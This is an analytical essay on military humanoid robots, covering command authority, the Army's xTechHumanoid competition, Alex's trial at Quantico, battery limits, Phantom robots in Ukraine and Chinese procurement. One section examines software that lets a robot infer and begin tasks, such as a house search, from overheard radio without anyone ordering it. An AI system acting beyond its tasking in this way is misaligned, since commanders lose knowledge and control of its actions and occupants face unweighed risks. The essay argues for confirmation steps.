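Soldiers don't get complete orders either, which is the best reply to the building example. In a passage quoted in Small Wars Journal, the nineteenth-century Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke advised commanders to order only what was absolutely necessary and let the next level down add the detail. A corporal sent into the same house would also have to decide what to do about the door and the shouting man, and nobody would conclude that the lieutenant had lost command.

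This reply refutes the view that any discretion given to subordinates removes their commander's authority. But armies leave gaps in a corporal's orders because of what they know about corporals. The lieutenant has trained with him and has probably seen him make mistakes. A corporal who hears a baby crying behind a locked door knows without instruction that the search has changed. Developers can rehearse a robot in thousands of simulated houses, more than any corporal will ever enter. This is a real advantage, but they learn much less from it about what a trained network will do in a house unlike the simulated ones.

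A back brief from a machine may also be weaker evidence that the order will be followed. The corporal who explains the plan is the one who will carry it out, but in a layered design such as Figure's, the software that interprets words is separate from the software that moves the limbs. A correct restatement of the order would therefore not show that the robot's movements will follow it. Testers would have to check the connection between the two layers.

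In some ways a robot could be a better subordinate than a person. It does not get angry or tired, it can keep a full record of what it saw and did, and it may apply an explicit limit more consistently than a frightened twenty-year-old would. But robots running the same software share its faults. A corporal who mistakes a torch for a pistol makes that error in one house, whereas a faulty software update could repeat it in every house the army searches that day.

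The corporal can question the order, refuse it if it is unlawful, and face punishment for what he does in the house. Punishment would not matter to a robot, so people have to answer for its conduct. Hepworth and colleagues suggest giving robots the equivalent of a rank to show what they are fit to do and where they belong in the flow of information. That could remind soldiers of a robot's limits, but it could also encourage them to treat it as a comrade. In an imagined example from the same paper, soldiers might think a supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant out of loyalty, when the cause is a quirk in how its software weighs familiar data.

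All this supports giving a robot some discretion, but less than the corporal has. Discretion makes most sense for tasks where testers have measured how the robot behaves and the commander can reverse the result, such as choosing a path across an empty yard. Dealing with the man at the top of the stairs meets neither condition at present.

### A robot that nobody has tasked

So far, someone has always given the robot an order, but software from Velocity Explorations, an American company, may have removed that step. The company was one of five winners of xTechHumanoid, the US Army's humanoid competition, in September 2026. According to Military Times, its software let a robot monitor radio traffic between people, interpret their movements and tasks, build a picture of the battlefield and determine how to act. In *How Robotics Competition Champions are Shaping the Future of Military Tech*, written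 for the Army, Kent describes the software as translating "trusted information and command intent into discrete actions".

The two descriptions have very different implications for mission authority. In Kent's, the software turns a commander's intent into steps. In the Military Times version, the software works out a job for the robot from what people say to one another. Both could be accurate for different parts of the same product. The difference may also matter beyond one company, because *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers* (Hepburn, 2025) lists military doctrine and training among the things the competition is meant to inform.

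A robot that infers its own tasks could be very useful. If a medic says over the radio that the north side is short of water, the robot carries some over. A thoughtful soldier would do the same, and it would be unreasonable to require a formal order. But suppose a tired sergeant says, "Somebody ought to look in that house," and the robot goes in. The sergeant may have been thinking aloud or talking about another house. He may also have had no right to order a search, or an enemy who had broken into the radio network could have imitated his voice.

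In this case, nobody set an aim or limits for the search or assigned it to the robot. The lieutenant still has the right to stop it, but she may not know that it has begun. The repaired separation argument does not help, because it depends on people setting the ends and the robot filling in the details. Here the second premise fails as well, because the software put together an end from remarks that people made to each other for other reasons.

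Defenders could answer that the commander's standing intent covers the robot's actions, just as it covers a soldier who helps without being asked. This argument is convincing for the water, because the commander could approve a list of low-risk jobs in advance, and the robot would then be following a standing order triggered by radio traffic. Entering a house is different because it exposes the occupants to risks that no one with authority has considered.

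One safeguard is to separate listening from acting. Defense Advancement's *Australian Army Explores Using AI For Command and Control* (2021) describes a project with Microsoft to transcribe and analyse voice traffic on combat radio. If such software makes a mistake, a person may still catch it before anyone or anything acts on it. A humanoid could similarly propose the search to the lieutenant and wait for her answer, but carry water without asking. It would also need to identify which speakers on the network may give it which orders. Neither Military Times nor Kent mentions a confirmation step or reports how often Velocity's software inferred the right task, so an army considering the software should ask for both before letting a robot act on what it overhears.

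## Why armies want a human-shaped machine, and how far current ones fall short

The usual reason for an army to want a robot with legs and hands is that people built the places where it has to work. Software that picks up tasks from radio traffic doesn't need a humanoid, since it could run as well on a tracked vehicle. But stairs suit a human stride, and a shovel is made for someone with two arms and a back that bends. In Reuters' *Fight! Robot packs a punch against human opponent* (2023), Robert Griffin, who leads the robotics group at IHMC, names stairs, ladders and debris as indoor obstacles that a humanoid could handle much as people do.

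MIT's *Humanoid Robot Roadmap*, which covers search and rescue, says that a humanoid can use its legs, arms, hands and feet together to climb, open doors, clear debris or steady itself on an uneven structure. For example, it could brace one hand against a wall while dragging a beam off a staircase with the other, which a small tracked robot with a single arm could not do.

Supporters also argue that a humanoid could save money. If one machine can climb, open doors and use ordinary tools, an army could buy it instead of separate robots for scouting, carrying loads and bomb disposal. The army would then need only one stock of spare parts and one course for operators.

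Jordan Coker, a research engineer at the American firm Aptima, argues in *Army xTechHumanoid Competition Highlights Aptima's Fully Autonomous Robot Mobility Research* that a humanoid sent ahead of soldiers will run into many of the obstacles they would, and so will show them what to expect. That works only if the robot gets stuck where a person would. Coker also says that most robots today fail when something unexpected happens, so a robot may get stuck because of its software in places a soldier could cross.

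The human shape matters most in buildings an army does not control. An army can lay ramps in its own depots and fit self-driving equipment to its own trucks, which is probably simpler than putting a robot in the driver's seat, but it cannot adapt a stranger's house before searching it.

### Wheels, tracks and four legs

Simpler machines can already do many of the other jobs. The US Army has a ground vehicle, the Small Multi-Purpose Equipment Transport, that carries loads for its infantry. The Army's *Human-Machine Integration* lists it as a programme of record, which means it has an established place in the defence budget. The Army has also added an autonomy kit and other payloads so that the vehicle can do more than carry loads. An experimental version called ORIGIN accepts interchangeable modules, including a remotely operated weapon station. A machine can therefore serve many purposes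 without looking like a person. This weakens the budget argument for the humanoid, which has to beat a vehicle with attachments as well as a set of single-purpose robots.

Four-legged robots compete with humanoids on rough ground. The U.S. Army's *Army, West Point hit milestone with robotics project* describes an older project in which engineers fitted four of Boston Dynamics' Spot robots with the Army's navigation package for reconnaissance in the terrain that infantry covers. Such a robot can climb stairs, and if one foot slips, it has three others to support it. It is poorly built for reaching a high shelf or swinging a two-handed tool, so the strongest case for a humanoid is a job that combines stairs with that kind of work.

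Legs are an expensive way to move. Each of the 29 joints in IHMC's humanoid robot Alex has a motor to buy, power and eventually repair, while a wheeled cart needs only a few motors. Local Pulse's *Meet Alex, IHMC's Next Generation Humanoid Robot* (2025) calls Alex a multimillion-dollar project, but that cost covers several years of research and is a poor guide to the price of a production model.

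Humanoids also carry little for their weight. IHMC says Alex, which weighs 85 kilograms, can continuously carry at least 15 kilograms, or about 18 percent of its weight. Volný's *Armáda USA vybrala humanoida Alex pro místa, kde vojákům hrozí smrt* compares it with two commercial robots. Boston Dynamics' Atlas weighs 90 kilograms and can carry 30, and Figure 03 weighs 61 and can carry 20. Volný considers Alex's payload enough for entering a ruined house and sending back information, but modest for hauling heavy equipment.

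A humanoid that can do many jobs still does them one at a time, so it cannot replace two specialised machines if a platoon needs water carried and a door opened at the same time. It could replace them if each worked only an hour or two a day, at different times. Developers would also have to train and test the humanoid for every job, because a robot that can grip a shovel cannot necessarily dig with it.

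Humanoids also fall. In April 2025, 21 of them entered a half-marathon in Beijing, on a course with slopes of no more than 9 degrees. Each could have a remote controller and three human helpers. Today Headline's *Chinese humanoid robots get reality check in half-marathon debut* reports that six finished. The winner took 2 hours 40 minutes, fell once and needed three battery changes. Humanoids have improved a good deal since then, but Baptista, reporting for Reuters in September 2026, still found that they used a lot of energy and were unreliable outside controlled demonstrations.

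### The US Army's competition

The US armed forces coordinate their work on humanoid robots through the Humanoid Community of Collaboration, set up in December 2023 to advance the technology and bring it into military use. The group and xTech, the Army programme that runs prize contests for companies, organised xTechHumanoid to find out what industry could already offer.

The maintenance-robotics community also has a stake in the answer. NCMS's *Joint Summit Robotics in Sustainment 9*, the programme for a maintenance-robotics meeting held alongside the final trial, lists among its intended results "proactive" funding decisions for humanoids and a briefing to raise awareness among senior leaders. This is a reason to give more weight to what the robots did than to the official enthusiasm, though it does not show that the judging was biased.

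The organisers set a broad list of tasks. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robot umanoide Alex tra i vincitori della sfida dell'Esercito USA*, the competition documents cover:

- reconnaissance and surveillance
- clearing obstacles
- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- maintenance
- firefighting
- guarding installations
- attack and defence in towns

Military Times adds checkpoint security and crossing gaps, and quotes the plan to test the tasks within a small-unit combat mission.

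Companies could submit a five-page paper, with an optional video, from August to October 2025. The Army received 103 papers and chose ten finalists. Each finalist got $25,000 and went through technical reviews before the trial. Nine of them demonstrated their technology at the Marine Corps base at Quantico, Virginia, on 9 and 10 September 2026, and the Army named five winners the next day.

Hepburn's launch notice offered $75,000 each to up to two winners with complete robots and $30,000 each to up to three with components. Including the finalists' payments, the advertised maximum was $490,000. The Army chose one complete robot and four components. At the advertised rates, these winners would share $195,000, but Kent's announcement of the winners does not give the sums paid. Winners can also compete for follow-on contracts from a pool of up to $1.25 million. Volný describes the pool as money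 for a prototype for further tests and notes that the Army has announced no plan to buy Alex in quantity or put it into service.

### Why only one winner brought a whole robot

The rules partly explain this, because they reserved places for components from the start. The launch notice allowed up to six complete robots and up to four components, but the final turned out differently. NCMS's timetable gives two finalists, IHMC and Vision One, a 40-minute session in the morning and a separate pitch in the afternoon. The other seven have a single session each, probably because only IHMC and Vision One had a complete robot to demonstrate outdoors. If so, the Army filled most of the final with components, either because few companies offered whole robots or because few of the robots looked good enough. Kent's announcement does not break down the 103 papers, so it is hard to tell which.

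The components address problems that a complete robot would otherwise have. ACES Group entered a power system with storage ranging from large field installations to a robot's own battery, and Hydroplane entered a compact generator that runs on hydrogen. Ras Labs showed fingertip sensors that detect force, shape and slip, which could give remote operators some of the sense of touch they lack. Velocity Explorations won with its radio-monitoring software. 24 Kanal sees the result as a list of unsolved problems, which seems right.

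Aptima, which did not win, was developing software meant to let a robot free a trapped foot or recover from a slip without human help. The company trains the software in thousands of simultaneous simulations, but Coker put it at level three or four on the standard nine-level scale of technical readiness, where level nine is a system proven in use.

The Office of Naval Research was already paying for the only complete robot to win, so that robot was not a new discovery either. The launch notice barred anyone under government contract for related work. This might have excluded IHMC if read literally, but the organisers presumably read it more narrowly.

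The Army ran a different kind of contest for uncrewed ground vehicles, which it was looking to buy while it was still finding out what humanoids could do. Kent (2025), in *Army Seeks Novel Autonomous Ground and Launched Effects Solutions*, describes a search for mature, ready-to-deploy technology with $2 million in cash prizes, about four times the humanoid total. An Army regiment hosted the final in Germany in March 2026. Defence Blog's *U.S. Army awards XTech win to ABRIS DG unmanned support vehicle* reports the company's statement that its vehicle was one of five winners and that it gained access to a ten-year contract on an Army marketplace.

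### What Alex did at Quantico

Before the Quantico trial, IHMC demonstrated Alex outdoors to the Office of Naval Research in Maryland in May 2026. Volný reports that the robot crossed gravel, slippery surfaces and uneven pavement with no power cable or safety line. Griffin's aims for Quantico were modest. He told Military Times that he wanted the robot to move around unsupported at a reasonable pace and respond to commands.

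In a video described by Military Times, Alex walked through a field in response to voice commands, then through woods and across gravel while a person steered it by remote control. It picked up a small shovel, began to dig and tried to pour the dirt into a bucket, but missed. Finally it collapsed, and people took it away on a gurney.

On the field, a person chose where the robot went and software chose its steps, which matches the division between command and task that officials often describe. In the woods, the person also steered. Military Times does not explain the change, and the team may have planned it. Georgia Tech's *Upcoming Events* (2026), which advertises a talk by Griffin, describes IHMC's software as able to bring in a human when the robot meets uncertainty. That is a sensible precaution, but the robot removes less danger if a soldier has to follow it through the woods with a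 remote control.

The collapse is also hard to interpret because Military Times gives no cause. IHMC's outdoor session was due to last 40 minutes, well short of Alex's published battery life, so an empty battery seems unlikely unless the robot had been running beforehand. People had to move the robot on a gurney. If it collapsed in a doorway under fire, soldiers would have to leave the 85-kilogram robot blocking their way or expose themselves to drag it out.

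A wheeled or tracked vehicle may also do well in fields, in woods and on gravel. The account of the video mentions no doors or stairs, the obstacles that best justify the human shape. TecnoAndroid notes that scouting inside buildings is still a development goal for Alex. The goal is plausible because the robot had walked through doors in March 2026, but the Quantico performance provides little evidence that Alex can achieve it.

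Griffin said that each of the Army's requirements was "beyond what is possible given the current state of the art", and that no robot can run at 28 miles an hour while carrying 50 pounds and operating for 24 hours. He may have combined separate requirements in that example to make his point. The table compares his example with IHMC's own figures for Alex, as given in Teknófilo's *El Ejército de EE. UU. apuesta por Alex, un robot humanoide*.

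| | Alex | Griffin's example | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | At least 1.5 m/s | 28 mph (12.5 m/s) | Up to 8 times |
| Load | At least 15 kg | 50 lb (22.7 kg) | Up to 1.5 times |
| Endurance | At least 2 hours | 24 hours | Up to 12 times |

Load is the smallest of the three problems. Atlas is already rated to carry more than 50 pounds, so Griffin's claim about each requirement looks too strong for load. The required speed of 28 miles an hour is roughly what Usain Bolt reached at the fastest point of his record 100-metre sprint, and an army hardly needs that to search a house. Alex's 1.5 metres a second is a brisk human walk, fast enough to keep up with a foot patrol.

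### A day's work in batteries

Limited endurance is harder to dismiss, because a sentry post or a supply route may need a machine all day. If the robot Alex had to work for 24 hours on batteries that each last exactly two hours, and changing one took no time, it would use 12 batteries. It would start with one installed, so it would need 11 changes.

The two-hour figure may be too high or too low. Volný points out that IHMC has not published the conditions behind it, so it could refer to walking, carrying a load or something less demanding. Teknófilo adds that the published figures do not show how an armoured version would perform on a military mission. Boston Dynamics (2026) rates Atlas's battery life at four hours, or two with heavy lifting. If hard work also halved Alex's time, the number of battery changes would more than double. A careful commander would also reserve some charge for the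 walk back.

Other makers claim longer run times. Humanoid's *ALPHA BIPEDAL* describes a robot with the same height and number of joints as Alex and an average run time of four hours, and Volný reports five hours for Figure 03. The makers may have measured run time differently, but these figures show how much a better battery would help.

| Assumption | Hours per battery | Batteries for 24 hours | Changes |
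|---|---|---|---|
| Alex, if heavy work halves its time | 1 | 24 | 23 |
| Alex, keeping a fifth of the charge in reserve | 1.6 | 15 | 14 |
| Alex, as published | 2 | 12 | 11 |
| Atlas under light work, or Humanoid's robot | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Figure 03 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

At a base with electricity, even 11 battery changes a day would be little trouble. Atlas can change its own battery in three minutes, and a battery takes an hour and a half to charge. If Alex could match those times, the changes would take 33 minutes a day, and two batteries would be enough, with one charging while the other was in use.

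Away from a power supply, somebody has to carry charged batteries. IHMC's published specifications for Alex do not include the battery's capacity, so this estimate uses the battery in Valkyrie, a humanoid that weighs 300 pounds (136 kilograms). NASA (2023) lists that battery at 1.8 kilowatt-hours. Lithium-ion packs commonly store 150 to 200 watt-hours per kilogram, so a battery of that capacity would weigh 9 to 12 kilograms. Eleven spares would weigh 99 to 132 kilograms, more than Alex.

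With a payload of 15 kilograms, Alex could carry one spare and have 3 to 6 kilograms left for other cargo. The estimated weight of the spares may be too high, because Valkyrie is heavier than Alex. But even if Alex's battery were half the size, the spares would weigh more than three times Alex's payload. The humanoid was supposed to make wheeled load carriers unnecessary, but one would probably be needed to bring the spares forward.

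Griffin's example is much harder still if taken literally. A robot running at 28 miles an hour for 24 hours would cover 672 miles (about 1,080 kilometres). Alex covers about 10.8 kilometres on one battery, walking at 1.5 metres a second for two hours. Even if running used no more energy per metre than walking, which is optimistic, the robot would need about 100 batteries without carrying the 50 pounds.

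Better design can reduce the energy a humanoid needs. Wevolver's *Durus* describes an older research robot that walks heel to toe like a person, with ankle springs that store and release energy at each step. It could walk for more than five hours on its battery. But its designers aimed for efficient walking, while Alex also has to carry armour, survive impacts and use its arms, all of which add weight or use power.

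Hydroplane proposes generating electricity in the field. The company shrank a 10-kilowatt system it had designed for the Marine Corps, because a humanoid needs only a few kilowatts. Military Times reports the company's claim of about three times the energy density, apparently compared with diesel. Hydrogen does hold roughly three times as much energy by weight, but its tank weighs many times as much as the fuel, so a robot would benefit far less. The Army tested only whether the generator could power a humanoid, and Hydroplane did not run one on it at Quantico. Kent reports that the Humanoid Community of Collaboration will work on power and energy next.

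## Reconnaissance, sentry duty and sustainment

In February 2026, seven months before the US Army tested its humanoids on a training base, the San Francisco start-up Foundation Future Industries sent two humanoids to Ukraine for reconnaissance and sustainment. Sustainment is the military term for supply, transport, maintenance and medical support. The company calls this the first known deployment of humanoid robots in a combat theatre, according to The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots*. Chinese developers are interested in both jobs and in sentry duty. None of this work requires the robot to carry a weapon, but mistakes in some of it can still get people killed.

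### Two Phantom robots in Ukraine

Both robots were Phantom MK-1s. Politis' *Η Ουκρανία δοκιμάζει στο πεδίο της μάχης τα πρώτα ανθρωποειδή ρομπότ* gives the model's height as about 1.75 metres and its weight as 79 to 82 kilograms. Accounts differ on what the robots were sent to do. In March, *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company* (Levytska, 2026) relayed a TIME report that they would at first support reconnaissance at the front. The Next Web, drawing on CNBC, describes tests that focused on logistics in hazardous areas. Both accounts may be right if the company planned reconnaissance but mostly tested logistics.

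*This startup wants to build an army of humanoid robot soldiers* describes a closed pilot demonstration at an undisclosed location, within earshot of bombs. In a demonstration, the company usually chooses the tasks and has its own engineers nearby, which makes it a much easier test than giving the robot to a supply platoon for a month.

Neither The Next Web nor Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots* identifies who operated the robots or how much they did without help. A person can steer a Phantom manually; *Humanoid robots going to war* describes a visiting journalist doing so with a virtual-reality headset. Politis describes a design in which the robot may handle its own movement and navigation, while a person controls any decision that could kill. That rule about weapons does not establish who chose the route to a crate in Ukraine, or who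 took over if the robot got stuck.

Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, told CNBC that the tests proved the robots could do supply pickups that now expose soldiers to danger. The Next Web's account of the interview gives no distances, number of attempts or success rate. The Ukrainian defence ministry declined to comment on the project, and the US Defense Department did not answer journalists' questions, according to The Public's *Ukraine is already testing humanoid robots on the front line*. The robots probably were delivered, but even that claim comes largely from Foundation. Ukrinform, the Ukrainian state news agency, repeats it in *US start-up plans to send new humanoid military robots to Ukraine*, but attributes its account to CNBC.

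The closest thing to a Ukrainian verdict is a headline in Militarnyi, which covers defence for a Ukrainian readership, calling the robots' suitability for the battlefield limited. The verdict is Militarnyi's reading of a CNBC report, and no Ukrainian unit has endorsed it. The article gives three good reasons, all taken from CNBC: the robot carries only about 20 kilograms, it is not waterproof, and its battery does not last long enough.

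Retelling also made the trial sound more warlike. RBC-Ukraine's *Роботи вже воюють в Україні*, citing Militarnyi, reports that the robots mostly carried ammunition and food to positions under fire, but Militarnyi mentions only logistical tasks in dangerous areas. Militarnyi's weaker claim is the better one to accept until a witness or footage supports the stronger one.

More useful results appeared in November. According to InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026), the trials showed that a robot in the field needs stronger joints, longer endurance and the ability to get up by itself after a fall. These findings are easier to believe than the claim of success because they don't make the product look good. They also fit what happened at Quantico, where people had to take IHMC's robot Alex away on a gurney.

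Foundation says its next model, the Phantom MK2, fixes much of this. InternetUA relays claims that it is protected against rain and dust and can carry 91 kilograms. Other reports give lower payloads. In March, bzh.life's *В Україну відправили двох гуманоїдних роботів Phantom* put the figure at about 80 kilograms, while The Next Web reports Pathak's promise to double the MK-1's payload, to about 40. The 91-kilogram figure is the most doubtful because it is more than the whole MK-1 weighs, whereas the MK-1 can carry about a quarter of its own weight and Boston Dynamics' Atlas about a third. Foundation plans to begin early production at the start of 2027, though InternetUA also reports that it ran short of cash in October and paid its staff late.

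Ukraine has since decided to develop its own humanoids. In July 2026 the defence ministry and Brave1, the state's defence technology cluster, announced a grant competition for them. Brave1's head, Andrii Hrytseniuk, said the first ones would be "simpler robots", according to *Ukraine to fund development of humanoid robots to help Armed Forces*. He gave the rapid development of humanoids in China and the United States as one of his reasons for the effort. The grants show that officials consider the idea worth some money, but they are not an endorsement of the Phantom.

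### What China is testing and buying

The public evidence from China consists mostly of plans, purchases and company claims. In September 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 100 Chinese documents, including procurement notices, academic studies, patents and material from defence companies. The documents show military institutions testing humanoids against battlefield requirements and trying to acquire robots and the technology to train them.

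The clearest statement of the tasks comes from a university competition run in June 2025 by the National University of Defense Technology, the leading research institution of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In one event, which simulated infiltration behind enemy lines, robots had to enter an area, map it and locate targets. In another, they had to check identities, inspect discipline and patrol a military base. The university described the contest partly as a proving ground for humanoids that would eventually "move toward the battlefield". Reuters does not report how well the robots performed, so the contest is evidence only of what the PLA wants them to do.

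The orders are small and vaguely described. In May 2025 the PLA invited bids for one humanoid robot, with installation and training. Four months later, a notice with a contact address at the same university was published for a system for "intelligent perception and dexterous operation". Reuters could not determine whether anyone won either order, or which robots any winners supplied.

In June 2026 the PLA set aside about $300,000, roughly the price of two Phantoms, for a data-collection system for humanoids. The system is meant to gather and label camera images, radar readings, records of movement, and information on which terrain the robots could cross. This spending may matter more than the tenders for robots, because a model trained on data from warehouses and kitchens has few examples of terrain such as bomb craters, and an army that wants robots to cross that terrain needs recordings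 of it. The spending also suggests that the PLA is still teaching humanoids to move and see, and is a long way from issuing them to infantry.

The arms maker Norinco advertises a more finished product. Its materials from August 2026 describe Fuxi, a full-size humanoid, as capable of sentry duty, all-weather reconnaissance, intelligent patrol and dangerous roles. Norinco also sells a teleoperation system for controlling humanoids from a distance, and says Fuxi can work with it. Reuters points out that remote control would avoid what many robotics experts consider the hardest problem, having the robot make every decision by itself.

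Remote control helps more with some of Fuxi's advertised jobs than with others. Someone who steers the robot through a contaminated tunnel doesn't have to enter it. But a sentry at a quiet barracks is mostly bored rather than in danger, and someone operating a robot sentry from a screen would still be bored. For sentry duty at home, robots therefore need to be truly autonomous, or one person must be able to supervise many of them. A remotely operated robot could already be worth having at a post under shellfire.

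Reuters found no sign of an armed humanoid in any operational PLA unit. Public documents might not reveal a secret unit, but the experts Reuters interviewed also doubt that the machines are ready. Malcolm Davis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute thinks humanoids are not yet practical on the battlefield but could be in five to ten years. The same period appears in a Chinese military study of robots in an urban assault. Wang Yonghua, a researcher at China's Academy of Military Sciences, wrote in November 2025 that humanoids still had unresolved problems in movement, perception and intelligence, and would need to become cheaper.

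In December 2026 Chinese state television showed the Norinco humanoid crawling under obstacles and laying a dummy charge. *Robot Soldiers In The Making* (Sruti, 2026) describes its purposes as reconnaissance, combat engineering and hazardous operations. La Nouvelle Tribune reported that the demonstration relied on a person in a motion-capture suit. This matters most at the obstacles, because getting under a barrier or through a broken wall is the part of a scouting trip for which an army would choose a humanoid over a vehicle. If the robot has to copy a person's movements there, it needs a good connection, and walls and rubble weaken radio signals.

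### A scout's report can start an attack

A robot that only observes can still contribute to harm if someone fires on what it reports. In the Chinese infiltration event, the second half, locating targets, is the part that leads to an attack.

The harm a robot's wrong report can do depends on who is nearby. According to Semafor's *Pentagon taps humanoid robot startups*, Foundation is training its robots to survey enemy territory and plans to deploy them on front lines where civilians are out of reach. Nearly everyone there is a soldier, so the worst mistake is to confuse one's own side with the enemy.

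The case for the human shape, though, depends on stairwells, ladders, basements and narrow corridors. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says in The Next Web's article that a humanoid could have an advantage there over tracked and four-legged robots. Families also shelter in such places during a bombardment, so a humanoid scout is most useful where its errors are most dangerous. By choosing empty front lines, Foundation gives up much of the humanoid's advantage.

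An accurate robot could still mislead a commander. Suppose 400 people remain in a town and 20 of them are enemy soldiers. The robot's software recognises 90 percent of the soldiers but also mistakes 5 percent of the civilians for soldiers. If the robot sees everyone once, it will correctly report 18 soldiers (20 × 0.90) and wrongly report 19 civilians as soldiers (380 × 0.05). The software would be right about nearly 95 percent of the people, yet more than half of the "soldiers" it reported would be civilians.

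Human scouts make this kind of mistake too, and a frightened one may make it more often. But a scout usually reports what he saw, such as "two men with rifles on the second floor." A commander who receives only a red marker on a map has much less to go on, and cannot tell whether the robot detected a rifle or mistook a broom for one.

Three choices in the design of the robot therefore matter a great deal:

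- whether it sends a picture or only a label
- whether it reports how sure it is
- whether it gives the time at which it looked

The time of a sighting matters because a family may go into a cellar twenty minutes after the robot saw gunmen there. The commander could also require a second source, such as an aerial drone, to confirm the target before anyone fires. But video takes far more radio capacity than a label, which may be all the robot can send from a basement, and a mortar crew may leave before a second source has looked. An army that uses robots for their speed will be tempted to drop the checks that slow them down.

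A humanoid may also not be the best scout. Mike LeBlanc, Foundation's other founder, says that humanoids could reach places that aerial drones cannot, such as bunkers and low shelters, according to bzh.life. Four-legged robots can reach many of these places too. Fortune's *Ukraine recruits robot dogs to replace soldiers on its front line* (2024) describes a robot dog that could detect mines, carry up to seven kilograms and operate for about two hours. Its operator, who worked for a British company, presented it to journalists as a way to spare highly trained reconnaissance soldiers. The robot dog is lower, steadier and harder to hit than a humanoid, so it is better suited to looking round a corner. A humanoid would be better if the scout had to lift a hatch or move a cupboard.

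Foundation's developers also suggest that a robot with a heat signature like a person's could confuse the enemy. As a decoy, it might draw fire away from soldiers. But friendly troops have thermal sights too, and they would need some way to tell the robot from a comrade.

### Whom a sentry challenges

Machines seem well suited to the watching part of sentry duty, because cameras do not tire. But a sentry also has to decide whom to challenge, how long to wait for an answer and when to wake everyone else.

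People can make most decisions about who may enter a base in advance. The robot at the gate compares a face and a pass with a list, opens the barrier if they match and calls a guard if they don't. The identity checks in the Chinese contest appear to be this kind of work. The likely harm is a delay for an authorized visitor, such as an electrician, because nobody updated the list, and a guard can correct that in a minute. Admitting an intruder with a stolen pass would be more serious, but human guards also make that mistake.

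Sentry duty is harder at a forward post at night. A man walking towards the post with one arm raised could be a farmer, an attacker, a soldier from the same platoon whose radio has failed, or someone trying to surrender. 404 Media's *Ukraine says Russians are surrendering to robots* shows that the last case is realistic, although the robots it describes are ground vehicles, not humanoids. A human sentry might remember that a patrol is an hour late and that one of its members had hurt his arm. A robot would have this information only if someone had entered it in a system the robot could read.

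An unarmed robot could still help by walking out to the man, shining a light on him and relaying his answer to a soldier behind cover. The soldier gains time and does not have to guess from a distance whether the raised arm holds a grenade. This works only if the robot's challenge is clear. Someone who meets a human-shaped figure in the dark may run or shoot before he realises it is a machine, and someone who speaks another language may not understand the challenge.

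The robot's software also has to choose when to raise the alarm. A guard makes the final decision, but the alarm influences it by changing what he expects. If the robot wakes him for every fox, he will soon ignore it. If it reports an attacker after a month of silence, he may come out firing. The officer who sets the alarm threshold should therefore know how often the robot was wrong at that setting.

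Sentry duty does not need legs most of the time. A camera on a pole can watch a fence all night without a battery change, and it cannot fall over. A humanoid could be useful for the few minutes when somebody has to look inside a car boot, take a document from a driver or go upstairs to investigate a noise. It might make sense for a base to keep watch with fixed cameras and keep one humanoid in a heated hut for these tasks.

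### The supply robots Ukraine already has

In sustainment, humanoids have to compete with machines already in use. First-person-view drones, which pilots steer into targets using the drone's camera, have made it extremely dangerous to drive supplies to the Ukrainian front or bring casualties back. The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches ‘Army of Robots’ initiative* reports that both sides increasingly rely on uncrewed ground vehicles, particularly for logistics.

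Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 7,000 combat and logistics missions in January 2026, mostly to supply positions, deliver ammunition and evacuate the wounded, according to defence ministry figures in Haber.ba's *Ukrajina pokreće “Vojsku robota”*. *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots* (2026), which summarises a TechRadar article, reports more than 66,000 missions for the year by mid-July, or roughly 10,000 a month. The comparison includes only two humanoids, both prototypes in a closed demonstration.

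A count of missions measures how much an army uses its vehicles, but not how often the supplies arrive or how many vehicles it loses. Ukrainian units also have a reason to log every trip. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Former Ukrainian defense minister unveils 'Army of Robots'*, they earn points for completed missions, including supply runs and evacuations by robot, and exchange them for equipment. Even if the true number of successful trips were half the official one, ground vehicles would still have a far longer record than any humanoid.

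Robotic ground vehicles are also far cheaper than humanoids. *Ukraine chính thức tài trợ phát triển robot chiến đấu hình người*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Lâm Đồng, reports that deliveries recorded on one Ukrainian procurement platform had reached 1,028 ground robots by mid-2026. They were worth about $11.7 million, or about $11,400 each on average. Militarnyi gives the price of a Phantom humanoid as about $150,000, roughly 13 times as much. The average covers a range of models, but no plausible mix would account for a gap that large. Báo Lâm Đồng adds that the ministry approved 67 new models of ground robot in the first half of 2026, none of them a two-legged humanoid.

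Foundation hopes to bring the price of a Phantom below $20,000, according to bzh.life. A humanoid would then cost less than two average vehicles. But the estimate is based on making 500,000 robots, and the company had planned to build only dozens in 2026.

Price matters more than usual for supply robots because the enemy destroys them. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that the lesson from Ukraine is to adapt rapidly and manufacture quickly and cheaply, whereas making a robot look human is complex and expensive. Juo-Min Chou of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research told Reuters that better humanoids could be useful in buildings, tunnels and ships, but that four-legged, tracked or wheeled robots would generally be cheaper and easier to deploy in large numbers for simple reconnaissance and supply.

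The Phantom MK-1's small payload is another reason to prefer a vehicle for resupply. The robot carries 20 kilograms, so it would need ten trips to move 200 kilograms of water and ammunition, while a vehicle able to carry the whole load would need one. Every extra trip gives a drone pilot another chance to spot the robot and follow it to the soldiers' dugout.

Vehicles also have limits. In April 2026 Ukrainian forces took an enemy position using only aerial drones and ground robots, according to Báo Lâm Đồng. The Indian Express notes that soldiers still have to occupy and secure the ground after assaults by ground vehicles alone. Those soldiers need food, batteries and ammunition in trenches and cellars that a vehicle may not be able to enter. Carrying supplies over those last few metres is the best opportunity for a humanoid.

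### Jobs that need hands

Mykhailo Fedorov lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister in July 2026 and launched a private initiative called the Army of Robots in September. He wants robots that fight, but also humanoids for simple tasks near the front. His examples, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, are reloading a machine gun, replacing a battery and installing a sensor. These tasks are short, need hands and have results that someone can check, so they are much better first jobs for a humanoid than carrying crates across a field.

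Engineers could also remove the need for hands. A bigger ammunition box means fewer reloads, and a vehicle can drop a sensor that works wherever it lands. A humanoid therefore makes most sense for equipment that an army already owns in large numbers and cannot cheaply change. Reloading a machine gun is a supply task, but unlike the other two examples, it keeps a weapon firing, so its effect on other people depends on who aims the gun.

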